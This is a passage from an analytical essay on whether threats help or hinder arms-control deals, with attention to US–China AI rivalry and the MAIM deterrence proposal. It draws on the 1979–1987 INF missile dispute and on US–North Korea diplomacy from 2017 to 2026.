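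The advantage may also matter less in China, where leaders cannot lose an election to someone who calls them weak. They do need the loyalty of the armed forces and the security services, which a leader with a tough reputation may find easier to keep. But other governments may doubt that he needs their approval. Putnam points out that a dictatorship is less able than a democracy to claim that domestic opposition rules out a deal, so American negotiators might dismiss a Chinese warning about hardliners as a bargaining trick.

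### Chinese reactions to American pressure on AI

Chinese officials do not appear to have responded publicly to MAIM by name, and the proposal comes from private citizens. The closest evidence is how those officials have reacted to other American pressure. Most of that pressure has concerned chips, and losing chips is less frightening than losing a data centre.

A remark by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, appears to have helped Chinese officials who wanted less dependence on American technology. In July 2025, after Washington decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip, a weakened model made for the Chinese market, Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators had begun to discourage companies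 from buying the chip. Beijing may have used the insult as an excuse, since it also wanted to support Chinese chip makers such as Huawei. Even so, the remark gave advocates of self-reliance a useful argument just as American policy was becoming less restrictive.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, gained a larger role in the process. On 31 July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20 chip, and mentioned calls by American legislators for advanced chips to include tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contained hidden controls. Chips that report their location are one of the main proposals for verifying an AI agreement, so the dispute affects the prospects for inspections. Chinese officials who see American tracking as espionage or sabotage would be unlikely to accept it, at least if American companies designed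 the system alone.

China's Ministry of State Security, whose minister has publicly warned about American AI, has also become more involved. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained. Such restrictions reduce contact between the people in each country who are best able to discuss technical limits.

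But security officials may not oppose every kind of limit. An agency that distrusts the United States may also distrust powerful AI that its own government cannot control, so it could support strict domestic rules for autonomous systems while rejecting American inspectors. Putnam observes that agreement can be easier when a country's internal disagreements do not simply divide hawks from doves. Such officials might find a deal more appealing if each government restricted its own companies and relied at first on limited verification, rather than starting with site visits.

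At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for China to become self-sufficient in AI, and also for systems to monitor AI risks and respond to emergencies. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations with the United States were harming cooperation on the risks. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) gave a similar warning. These statements show that some people in China support limits, but not how much influence they have.

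American pressure has coincided with a larger role for security bodies in China and a stronger preference for domestic technology. But China had reasons to seek both before the dispute over AI, and Xi has emphasised national security for years. Public sources cannot show who won arguments inside the Politburo, or what the winners would have done without American pressure.

### Can declared thresholds win over foreign opinion?

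Some supporters of deterrence expect a declared threat to do more than make the other state cautious. They suggest that a government announce in advance which AI projects it would disrupt and why. They expect analysts and voters in the other state to then realise how dangerous the AI race is and press their leaders to cooperate. In one version, European governments would make the threats, because they have less chance of winning the race themselves.

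The explanation could plausibly persuade people. Putnam argues that foreign messages can sway the undecided and encourage a domestic minority, especially when an issue is uncertain. One German sceptic accepted the 1978 stimulus after the normally cautious Bank for International Settlements endorsed the idea. A clear argument, backed by respected scientists, about the danger of AI systems that build their successors could give American or Chinese moderates something to quote.

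Adding a threat to the explanation may weaken it. A declared threshold has to be explicit and public, and Dafoe and colleagues associate both features with provocation. People who feel threatened may look for reasons to reject the argument, and their leaders will find it more embarrassing to accept. European governments would face the same problem, even though they are American allies. Putnam expects allies to persuade better than adversaries, but many Americans would stop regarding France as an ally if it threatened to disable a data centre in Texas.

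Publishing a narrow threshold might prevent a hasty attack, but this strategic reason for doing so therefore conflicts with the domestic reasons to avoid public threats. Governments could reduce the conflict by publishing the threshold as a common safety standard, promising to observe it themselves, and privately discussing the consequences of crossing it. The target's leader could also adopt a reciprocal standard without appearing to obey a foreign order. No experiment described here has compared a reciprocal threshold with a one-sided one, or a warning alone with the same warning plus a threat.

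## The missile dispute in Europe, 1977–1987

In December 1979 NATO threatened to station 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe and, in the same communiqué, proposed talks that could make them unnecessary. Eight years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. People who think a government should threaten and negotiate at the same time cite this case more often than any other. The officials involved were deciding about real weapons, unlike respondents to surveys about hypothetical crises, and many of their records are now open.

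### A deployment with an offer attached

The dispute began with the SS-20, a missile the Soviet Union began deploying in the mid-1970s to replace older models. It carried three warheads instead of one, and its crews could move and hide it. Its range of about 5,000 kilometres covered Western Europe but not the American mainland. In October 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, complained in a London speech that Soviet and American negotiators had neglected such missiles while bargaining over intercontinental ones.

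West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt worried about American resolve as well as Soviet power. NATO's doctrine of flexible response called for a reply in proportion to any attack, but it had no equivalent of the SS-20. If the Soviet Union fired one at West Germany, an American president could reply in kind only with intercontinental missiles, which might bring a Soviet strike on American cities. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), a book on the treaty covering these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), describes NATO's response as at least as much about the credibility of the alliance as about the Soviet threat.

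At a meeting in Brussels on 12 December 1979, NATO's ministers agreed to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with a single warhead (NATO 1979). Deployment would start in December 1983, which left four years for talks. The ministers promised to re-examine how many missiles they needed based on the results of the talks, and to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads from Europe as soon as they could. NATO's online summary, *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979), describes the arms control effort as a way "to obviate the need for such deployments".

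Not every ally hoped that Moscow would accept. British defence officials mainly wanted the new missiles, and for them arms control was "the price, not the prize", as Oliver Barton writes in the volume by Gassert and colleagues.

Soviet leaders saw NATO's decision as an escalation. According to the National Security Archive, some in Moscow called it the "last drop" that made them feel they had nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan, which the Soviet army did later that month. The Soviet government at first refused even preliminary talks unless NATO revoked the decision. It dropped that condition by July 1980, and talks began in Geneva that autumn. So the threat helped to wreck relations within weeks, but negotiations followed within a year. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) quotes the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff, who described the two sides'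 conduct in terms that fit the spiral model.

In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. Under this "zero option", the Soviet Union would scrap existing missiles in exchange for NATO not installing planned ones. Soviet negotiators wanted no new American missiles in Europe. They proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft for each side, with British and French nuclear forces counting towards the Western total.

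### The war scare and the walkout

In early November 1983, weeks before the first missiles were due, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the White House, concluded that the exercise might have unintentionally put US–Soviet relations on a "hair trigger". The board described the Warsaw Pact's response as "unparalleled in scale" and thought that some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO attack under cover of the exercise.

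Other assessments find much less danger. The CIA reported in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict with the United States. Nate Jones argues from documents declassified later that the Kremlin did fear war, while Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that it did not. Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack, is central to most accounts of the scare, but Miles finds that it was "nowhere near operational" at the time and that the Warsaw Pact's observers of the exercise were not alarmed.

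The board had access to all the American intelligence, but that intelligence was better evidence of what Soviet forces did than of why they did it. Miles has evidence from the Soviet side that observers were calm, but the generals and politicians above them may still have been alarmed, and researchers can no longer consult some of the Russian archives. It seems likely that some Soviet commanders took unusual precautions, but nobody has shown that they came close to launching an attack.

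Even a small risk matters when the result could be nuclear war. Suppose there was a one-in-three chance that Soviet leaders were truly afraid, and that such fear would lead to war one time in 200. The exercise then carried about a one-in-600 risk of war. These figures are invented, and the missile decision would account for only part of the risk, since NATO would have held exercises anyway.

The Pershing II made a surprise attack easier to imagine. Soviet officials and Western peace groups put its flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. Gassert and colleagues explain that the estimates differed because Warsaw Pact reconnaissance could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. Either way, Soviet leaders would have had very little time to recognise a false alarm.

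The scare may also have helped diplomacy. Reagan wondered whether the Soviets were "scared of us & think we are a threat", and wanted to meet them face to face to find out (National Security Archive, 2013).

On 23 November 1983, as NATO began deploying its missiles, the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks. The two sides did not negotiate about these missiles in 1984, while NATO continued deployment in West Germany, Italy and Britain.

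### From Geneva to zero

In January 1985 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to resume negotiations. A CIA chronology dates the first session to 12 March, within days of Mikhail Gorbachev becoming Soviet leader. Moscow had therefore given up its boycott before Gorbachev took power, even though the missiles were still arriving. It made its large concessions only after he became leader.

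| Date | Soviet position on intermediate-range missiles |
|---|---|
| 1981–83 | No new American missiles in Europe; 300 missiles and aircraft a side, counting British and French forces |
| Autumn 1985 | Some American cruise missiles may stay; SS-20 warheads to equal the American, British and French total |
| January 1986 | No Soviet or American missiles of this kind in Europe, as part of a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000 |
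| October 1986 | 100 warheads a side worldwide, none in Europe |
| February 1987 | A separate agreement, no longer tied to other arms issues |
| July 1987 | None anywhere, including missiles of shorter range |

The main obstacle to an agreement when Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986 was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Gorbachev wanted limits on it as part of a package, and Reagan refused. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev made the strongest case for separating the parts of the package in a memorandum of 25 February 1987. At a Politburo meeting the next day, according to notes the Archive has published, Gorbachev said that separating them and cutting 1,000 of the most powerful Soviet missiles would make the biggest impression on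 world opinion. Moscow announced the change two days later.

By then some of the governments that had made the offer did not want to honour it. Margaret Thatcher in Britain and Helmut Kohl, who had succeeded Schmidt in West Germany, thought that without the missiles NATO would struggle to deter the larger conventional forces of the Warsaw Pact. Both had pushed the deployment through reluctant parliaments. They gave way in 1987, Kohl after a dispute that nearly split his coalition. The US State Department's *Milestones* calls European public opinion decisive, because it strongly preferred the zero option. NATO therefore kept its promise to trade the missiles away partly because of voters who had never wanted them.

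Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it came into force on 1 June 1988. It gave each side three years to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, a total of 2,692, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s. The American total included 677 missiles of the two types that NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy. This was more than the 572 it had planned to deploy because the treaty also covered missiles in storage. The destroyed missiles amounted to only 3 to 4 per cent of the two countries' nuclear arsenals, and the treaty let each side remove and keep the warheads.

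Soviet negotiators accepted more intrusive inspections than the Americans had expected. Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were, and the other sent inspectors to check the figures and watch the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates of the Votkinsk factory that had assembled SS-20s, and they checked what came out. A Soviet team did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

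### Why the Soviet Union gave way

In 1992 George Bush claimed, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." The historian Lawrence Wittner quotes the remark in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* to dispute it. William Inboden's *The Peacemaker* is a leading recent statement of the same view, though a reviewer in The New Republic thinks it draws many of the wrong lessons. In his study of Shultz, Stephan Kieninger argues more moderately that the 1983 deployment signalled strength, and that Shultz combined it with a steady effort to build working relations with Moscow.

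The best evidence for the effect of the American missiles comes from Gorbachev. At a meeting on 4 October 1986 to prepare for Reykjavik, he compared the Pershing II to "a gun pressed to our temple". In a 2012 interview with The Moscow Times, he said that deploying the Soviet missiles had been a mistake because it allowed the United States to install Pershing IIs, and that this was why he had proposed eliminating both. The 1986 remark is the stronger evidence because he made it in private and before there was a treaty to defend, though he may have been trying to persuade doubtful colleagues. By 2012 he had reason to stress the danger he had removed, since the treaty had obliged his country to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

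Wittner notes that Gorbachev and his senior advisers Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin denied that American military power had intimidated them. Both accounts could be true, because a leader may want to remove one particular danger without feeling outmatched overall.

The timing does more to weaken the argument that Western strength produced the agreement. When NATO's new missiles started arriving in late 1983, the Soviet leaders then in power walked out of the talks. They came back just over a year later with no large concession. Gassert and colleagues add that by the mid-1970s some Soviet military planners had seen that a nuclear war in Europe would cancel out the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. NATO's decision and the growing hostility with Washington then left less room for such thinking. On this account, the threat strengthened Soviet hardliners for several years, and the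 reformers prevailed only after Gorbachev took office.

Another explanation credits the "new thinking" of Gorbachev's circle and the people abroad who influenced it. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces the work of scientists and physicians from both blocs, including the Pugwash movement, from Khrushchev's time to Gorbachev's. Reviewing the book, Abrams (2001) dismissed as conservative mythology the idea that Reagan's hard line was vital. Gorbachev himself said that the new thinking had absorbed the conclusions of scientists, physicians and antiwar groups (quoted in the History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*). Politicians often flatter their supporters in this way, so the remark alone proves little.

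Scientific advice did matter in Gorbachev's decision to sign a separate treaty on missiles in Europe. In 1983 Soviet leaders believed SDI could work. By early 1987, according to Savranskaya and Blanton in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Gorbachev's own experts had told him it was not feasible for the foreseeable future, which made the separate treaty much safer to sign. Conversations with American colleagues may have helped the experts reach that view. Three scientists who took part in such meetings recall them in Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, but they are describing their own achievements. Soviet physicists could also have reached the same conclusion without foreign help.

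Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the main cause was economic. They say changes in the structure of global production put material pressure on the Soviet Union and influenced its foreign policy more than scholars had thought. Gorbachev did regard the arms race as devastating for the Soviet economy. This explains why he wanted to reduce tension, but it explains this treaty less well, since giving up 4 per cent of an arsenal probably saved little money. Economic strain may also have made the missiles more effective as a threat, because a richer country could have answered them with a larger build-up.

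Reagan's part is disputed too. The historian Beth Fischer argued in 1997 that he reversed his approach to the Soviet Union in 1983 and 1984. She has since qualified this, and now argues that he always wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and built up American forces to bring the Soviets to negotiate. By late 1986 he also badly needed a success because of the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Savranskaya and Blanton think that Reagan and Gorbachev came to trust each other more through the summits of 1985 and 1986, and that the American threat therefore looked smaller to Moscow even though the missiles stayed where they were. That supports the argument that a threat needs to come with a believable promise.

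NATO's missiles best explain the form of the bargain, because without them the United States would have had little to trade for the SS-20s apart from the shorter-range Pershing IA. The change of Soviet leader, not the missiles, best explains why the bargain came in 1987. It is uncertain whether Gorbachev would have scrapped the SS-20s if NATO had deployed nothing. He did not always need a threat to make cuts, since in December 1988 he announced that he would reduce the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return.

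Pressure may still have shaped the terms Gorbachev accepted. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, reflected the American idea of a stable nuclear balance rather than the Soviet one. But this shows who did better in the negotiations, not whether pressure was the reason, and the Soviet Union was close to collapse when it signed.

### How missiles differ from sabotage

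NATO threatened to install similar weapons of its own, not to attack the SS-20s or the factories that made them. The Soviet Union could therefore refuse NATO's offer and keep every missile it had. When the talks failed, NATO installed its weapons without hurting anyone, so the Soviet delegation had no deaths to avenge when it returned to Geneva. A government that refused limits on AI and then lost a data centre to sabotage would find it much harder to return to negotiations.

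The missiles were also easier to trade than the means of sabotaging AI projects. Soviet inspectors could watch an American crew destroy a Pershing II, but no inspector can confirm that an intelligence service has given up all its secret ways into a rival's network.

The missiles were also easier to count than AI chips, although the difference is smaller than it seems. The SS-20 was mobile and easily concealed, so verifying the treaty required declarations and on-site inspections as well as satellites. The total ban helped, because after May 1991 a single SS-20 anywhere would have been a violation. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so a similar rule would work only if governments could agree to ban some activity completely, such as training above a fixed amount of computing power.

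The United States had not threatened to damage the Votkinsk factory that its inspectors were monitoring, and the missiles made there were about to be eliminated. This probably made it easier for the Soviet Union to let the inspectors in. By contrast, inspectors from a country that had threatened to sabotage AI projects would be visiting sites that their country might target.

The closest equivalent of NATO's decision would therefore be a threat to build. The United States could announce a large new AI programme with a starting date, and offer to cancel it if China accepted equal, inspected limits. Thatcher and Kohl were reluctant to lose the Pershing II, although it had no commercial value. Companies that owned new data centres would have far more reason to object to losing them, and China might respond to the announcement by speeding up its own AI development.

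The treaty also bound only two countries. China and others went on to build missiles of the ranges that the United States and the Soviet Union had given up. In 2014 the United States accused Russia, which had inherited the Soviet obligations, of breaking the treaty, and it withdrew in August 2019. An AI agreement between the United States and China could come under the same strain in much less than three decades, because an AI model is far easier to copy than a missile.

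## North Korea, from "fire and fury" to Singapore and after

In 1979 NATO threatened only to build missiles of its own, but in August 2017 Donald Trump threatened North Korea with destruction. Ten months later he met its leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore to discuss its nuclear weapons. Trump had already claimed credit for diplomacy between North and South Korea on 4 January 2018, when he asked on social media whether anybody believed the two countries would be talking if he had not been "firm, strong" and willing to use American power. If he was right, this is the best recent example of a frightening threat bringing a government to talks about a dangerous technology. But North Korea now has at least twice as many warheads as it did when Trump and Kim last met.

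### Threats without a clear line

North Korea launched its first two intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on 4 and 28 July 2017, according to CSIS's *North Korea Announces New ICBM, Hwasong-15* (2017). On 8 August, a reporter asked Trump about the country's nuclear capabilities, and he warned that any more threats against the United States would be "met with fire and fury like the world has never seen" (Trump, *Remarks Prior to a Briefing on the Opioid Crisis*, 2017).

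North Korea called this "nonsense" and announced that its army was drawing up a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American territory with a large air base. According to Fortune (2017), Trump then said that his statement might not have been "tough enough". On 11 August he wrote that military solutions were "locked and loaded" should North Korea "act unwisely". Meanwhile his defense secretary, James Mattis, warned that war would be "catastrophic" and said that diplomacy was "gaining traction".

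On 15 August North Korean media reported that Kim had reviewed the Guam plan and would watch American behaviour a little longer. North Korea never fired the missiles towards Guam, which is the best evidence that Trump's threat deterred something. But two weeks later it fired a missile over Japan, and on 3 September it carried out its sixth and most powerful nuclear test.

On 19 September 2017, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would "totally destroy North Korea" if it had to defend itself or its allies (*Statement by H.E. Mr. Donald Trump*, 2017). He also said that North Korea's only acceptable future was denuclearization, meaning giving up its nuclear weapons.

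In six weeks Trump had attached his threats to three different conditions, which were further North Korean threats, unwise behaviour, and an attack. He had not mentioned nuclear or missile tests, which Washington most wanted to stop. Kim could therefore explode a bomb underground without clearly meeting any of these conditions, and he had already made further threats without being attacked.

Kim answered Trump's United Nations speech in his own name. Scott Snyder, in *Kim Jong Un's Direct Response to Trump's Threatening UN Speech*, called the statement unprecedented and a rare view of Kim's thinking. In VOA's *Full Text of Kim Jong Un's Statement as Published by KCNAWatch*, Kim said that Trump's words "convinced me, rather than frightening or stopping me" that he had chosen the right path. He said he would consider the "highest level of hard-line countermeasure in history".

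North Korea then launched nothing until 29 November, when it tested a larger ICBM, the Hwasong-15. The government claimed that the missile could reach the whole American mainland (Pyongyang Times, *DPRK government issues statement*, 2017). Kim declared that he had achieved the goal of "completing the state nuclear force" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, *North Korea's New Missile Is Bigger and More Powerful, Photos Suggest*).

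### Kim's turn to talks

Kim's New Year address on 1 January 2018 combined a threat with an offer. According to the South China Morning Post's *Kim Jong-un says 'nuclear button is on my desk'*, he announced that North Korea would mass-produce and deploy warheads. He also suggested sending a delegation to the upcoming Winter Olympics in South Korea.

South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had already proposed delaying his country's annual military exercises with the United States. On 4 January he and Trump agreed to postpone them until after the Games. Five days later officials from the two Koreas met at Panmunjom, the truce village on their border. In February Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, attended the opening ceremony and brought Moon an invitation to a summit.

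In March, Moon's envoys visited Kim in Pyongyang, then flew to Washington and told Trump that Kim wanted to meet him. Trump agreed at once. On 20 April Kim told a meeting of his party's Central Committee that the country no longer needed to test nuclear devices or long-range missiles, and would stop. A week later he and Moon met at Panmunjom and declared "complete denuclearization" of the peninsula a common goal.

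The summit with Trump almost fell through over comparisons to Libya, which US officials used both as the model for a deal and as a threat if North Korea refused one. On 29 April John Bolton, Trump's new national security adviser, recommended the "Libya model", meaning a quick and complete handover of the weapons programme. North Korean officials thought of how Qaddafi had died after disarming. Trump said on 17 May that he did not have that model in mind, but added that Libya's "decimation" would probably await Kim if there was no deal. Vice President Mike Pence made the same point four days later.

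A North Korean vice foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, called Pence a "political dummy" and raised the possibility of a nuclear showdown. On 24 May North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site in front of foreign journalists. A few hours later Trump cancelled the summit, citing "open hostility". North Korea replied mildly that it was still willing to talk, Kim met Moon again on 26 May, and Trump restored the summit on 1 June.

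### Singapore and Hanoi

The joint statement that Trump and Kim signed in Singapore on 12 June 2018 contained four commitments:

- The two countries would establish new relations.
- They would try to build a lasting peace on the Korean Peninsula.
- North Korea would work towards the peninsula's complete denuclearization.
- They would recover the remains of prisoners and missing soldiers from the Korean War, and return immediately those already identified.

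Trump also promised unspecified security guarantees. International Business Times UK's *Trump Touted a 'Very Special Relationship' With Kim Jong Un* notes that the agreement had no detailed timetable or means of verification. Even its main goal, denuclearizing the Korean Peninsula, was ambiguous, because North Korea had long taken this to cover American nuclear protection of South Korea as well as its own bombs. At a press conference afterwards, Trump went beyond the statement and announced a halt to joint exercises with South Korea, calling them provocative.

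They met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. Mint's *How Kim Jong Un gets away with building nukes and ghosting Trump*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026, describes the two sides' positions. Kim offered to close some facilities at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, if the United Nations lifted the sanctions that limited the country's trade. The Americans wanted a freeze on the whole nuclear and missile programme, followed by a road map to full disarmament. North Korea's foreign minister said his side had asked for relief from only five of eleven sanctions resolutions. American officials replied that those five contained nearly everything that mattered. Both could be right, since Kim had no reason to ask for relief from sanctions that did little harm. Trump left without an agreement.

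Inspectors would have needed a list of nuclear sites, which North Korea never supplied. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had visited Yongbyon several times, warned in November 2018 that Kim would probably see a full declaration as a list of targets for the American military.

### A pause in tests and a growing arsenal

The diplomacy produced one limit that held for a time. North Korea stopped testing nuclear devices and long-range missiles, and the United States suspended or reduced its large exercises with South Korea. Neither side wrote this exchange into a treaty. It resembled the "freeze for freeze" that China had proposed in March 2017 and Washington had rejected. Verifying the testing halt did not require inspectors, because seismographs detect underground nuclear explosions and satellites and radar detect missile launches.

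After Hanoi, North Korea resumed short-range missile tests. Kim said at the end of 2019 that he no longer felt bound by the pause, though he did not launch another full-range ICBM until March 2022. The bargain had never covered North Korea's factories, so they could keep producing warhead material during the summits.

| Date | Estimate of North Korean warheads | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
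| 2019 | 20–30 | Wall Street Journal |
| January 2025 | 50 | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) |
| January 2026 | 60 | SIPRI |
| August 2026 | 57 | Trump |
| August 2026 | 80–120 | South Korea's defence minister |

Nobody outside North Korea has counted its nuclear weapons, so the figures are estimates. The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* gives SIPRI's figures and its estimate that the country has enough material for at least 30 more warheads. VOA's *SIPRI,북한 보유 핵탄두 추정치 50기에서 60기로 상향 조정* (2026) reports that SIPRI stresses the uncertainty of its estimate of 60 warheads, and that it classes all of them as stored separately from their missiles. CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) gives the higher figure of up to 120. Some of the apparent growth since 2019 may reflect better information, but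 no estimate suggests that the arsenal shrank.

The missiles have also become harder to destroy. According to Mint, North Korea used to rely mainly on liquid-fuelled ICBMs that crews had to fuel on the launchpad, where an enemy could see and strike them. It now has solid-fuelled missiles that it can fuel in advance and launch from vehicles. An American threat to strike first is therefore less believable than it was in 2017, regardless of how much that threat influenced Kim's decision to build these missiles.

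### The second attempt, 2025–2026

Trump returned to office in January 2025 wanting another summit. He wrote to Kim, but North Korean diplomats in New York refused the letter, Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean diplomats reject Trump's latest 'love letter' to Kim* (2025) reported that June. The two leaders had exchanged 27 letters during Trump's first term. The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had arranged for a group to wait outside North Korea's mission and push a letter into a diplomat's hands. The diplomat returned it unopened at a United Nations meeting.

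In February 2026 Kim offered the United States a choice between peaceful coexistence, if it accepted his nuclear programme, and "eternal confrontation". In August Trump ordered a reduction in exercises with South Korea, called them "very insulting" to Kim, and said that the two would meet that year. Kim Yo Jong replied that she knew of no contact between them and dismissed the smaller exercises as unimportant, though she called the leaders' relationship "excellent" (The Straits Times, *Trump says will meet North Korea's Kim in 2026*, 2026). In October Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that North Korea was looking for a "costly public signal" and that reducing the exercises was not enough (The Straits Times, *US, South Korean officials see little chance of Trump-Kim meeting in 2026*, 2026).

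Trump visited Asia in November and left on the 19th without seeing Kim. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had discussed a formal end to the Korean War, liaison offices, and a statement that would neither recognise North Korea as a nuclear power nor call for it to disarm. In return, the United States would have sought caps on nuclear and missile tests. People familiar with the discussions said Kim had set conditions that Washington could not accept, but an administration official denied that there had been any effort to arrange a meeting. The International Atomic Energy Agency has reported that North Korea is expanding a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to Fakti's *Trump* (2026).

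So the 2026 proposal would have asked for roughly the limit Kim had already accepted in 2018. In Hindustan Times' *Trump's renewed outreach to Kim Jong Un stalls*, Victor Cha, a former American negotiator, says many experts now think talks may have to aim at arms control instead of complete disarmament.

### Did the military threats work?

If fear of an American attack drove Kim to negotiate, he should have become more cautious soon after the threats. He did shelve the Guam plan, and he launched no missiles for two and a half months after mid-September. But between the first threat and the New Year address he tested his most powerful bomb and his longest-range missile. In January he argued that his weapons made it impossible for the United States to start a war, so he did not seem to expect an attack then either.

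A frightened leader would hide his fear, so Kim's defiant statement does not rule this explanation out. The threats may also have influenced other governments. Moon declared on 15 August 2017 that nobody could take military action on the Korean Peninsula without South Korea's consent, and the danger of war gave him a strong reason to seek talks. China may have supported tougher sanctions partly to prevent an American strike. On this view, the threats helped to start the diplomacy by alarming the countries that would have suffered most from a war, and had little direct effect on Kim.

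Trump was friendly to Kim in 2025 and 2026 but got no meeting, which his supporters could take as evidence that only threats work. By then, though, Kim had more warheads and a military alliance with Russia, so his refusals are ambiguous evidence. Governments may also threaten most when a rival's programme is close to success, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the programme's progress.

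### Did sanctions force him?

In 2017 the Security Council banned most North Korean exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and cut the country's fuel imports. If sanctions explain Kim's turn to diplomacy, we would expect him to have sought talks as his income fell, made sanctions relief his main demand, and become more willing to negotiate as the losses grew.

The figures below are estimates by South Korea's trade agency, and exclude trade between the two Koreas.

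| Year | North Korean exports | Diplomacy with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.8 billion | No negotiations on limits |
| 2017 | $1.8 billion | Threats and tests |
| 2018 | $0.24 billion | Singapore summit |
| 2019 | $0.28 billion | Hanoi summit; talks stall |
| 2020 | $0.09 billion | No negotiations |

Kim made his overture before sanctions had done most of their damage (exports fell by a further 86 per cent in 2018), but he could have foreseen it. In his New Year address he acknowledged an "unprecedented" level of sanctions and called for more self-reliance, according to The Diplomat's *3 Takeaways From Kim Jong Un's 2018 New Year's Address* (2018). Rüdiger Frank, in 38 North's *Kim Jong Un's 2018 New Year's Speech* (2018), read the speech as admitting that sanctions hurt but refusing to yield, with some hope of economic cooperation from the South. On 10 January Moon thanked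 Trump and said that the inter-Korean talks could be a result of American-led sanctions and pressure, but he had a reason to be generous because he needed Trump's support for the talks.

Sanctions explain what Kim wanted from a deal better than they explain why he negotiated when he did. The strongest evidence that they influenced him is that at Hanoi he asked for relief from exactly the measures that restricted his trade. The evidence against is that he did not return to negotiations in 2020, even though exports nearly vanished. But he had closed the border himself to keep out Covid-19, so lifting sanctions would have helped him less than before. The sanctions have weakened since then. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored them, and North Korea earns money from stolen cryptocurrency.

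### Had he simply finished the missile?

Kim may have been waiting until he could negotiate as the leader of a nuclear power. If so, we would expect him to have ignored offers of talks while his engineers were still working, changed course soon after a successful launch, and offered to give up tests but keep the weapons.

Moon proposed military talks in July 2017, but North Korea did not take up the offer. Kim made his overture 33 days after the Hwasong-15 flight, and in April 2018 he justified the test pause by saying that the work was complete. At Hanoi he offered to give up production sites but no finished warheads. One difficulty with his claim of completion is that the missile had flown only once, on a steep path that did not show whether a warhead could survive re-entry on a normal one. Engineers judging only performance would have wanted more flights, so "completion" was partly a political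 decision that Kim could time to suit himself.

The earlier bargaining model helps show why the milestone mattered. Suppose that before the November launch Kim valued further tests at 100, and a summit and suspended exercises together at 60. He would refuse to stop testing. If the successful launch cut the value of further tests to 40, he would accept the same offer, even if nobody had threatened him. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how an observer could credit a threat for a concession that Kim had become willing to make for other reasons.

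### Did South Korea bring them together?

If Seoul's mediation was the cause, diplomacy should have followed South Korean initiatives and recovered from setbacks when South Korean officials stepped in. Moon proposed the delay in exercises, his envoys carried the invitation to Washington, and he met Kim two days after Trump cancelled the summit. Bolton wrote in his memoir *The Room Where It Happened* (2020) that the diplomacy was South Korea's creation, and claimed that Moon's national security adviser had all but admitted suggesting the invitation to Kim. Bolton had reason to blame someone else for a policy he disliked, but officials who supported the diplomacy also credited Seoul.

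But Moon was in office both before and after the breakthrough. He failed to get talks in mid-2017 and could not revive them after Hanoi, though he remained president until 2022. In 2025 a later president, Lee Jae-myung, stopped loudspeaker broadcasts across the border, and North Korea stopped its own noise transmissions in return. Pyongyang otherwise kept to its policy of disengagement and seemed to have lost interest in Seoul as a route to Washington, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Seoul and Washington must coordinate North Korea strategy* (2025). A mediator seems to have helped only when Kim already wanted to talk, though without Moon a summit might not have happened so quickly.

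### Did he want the summit for its own sake?

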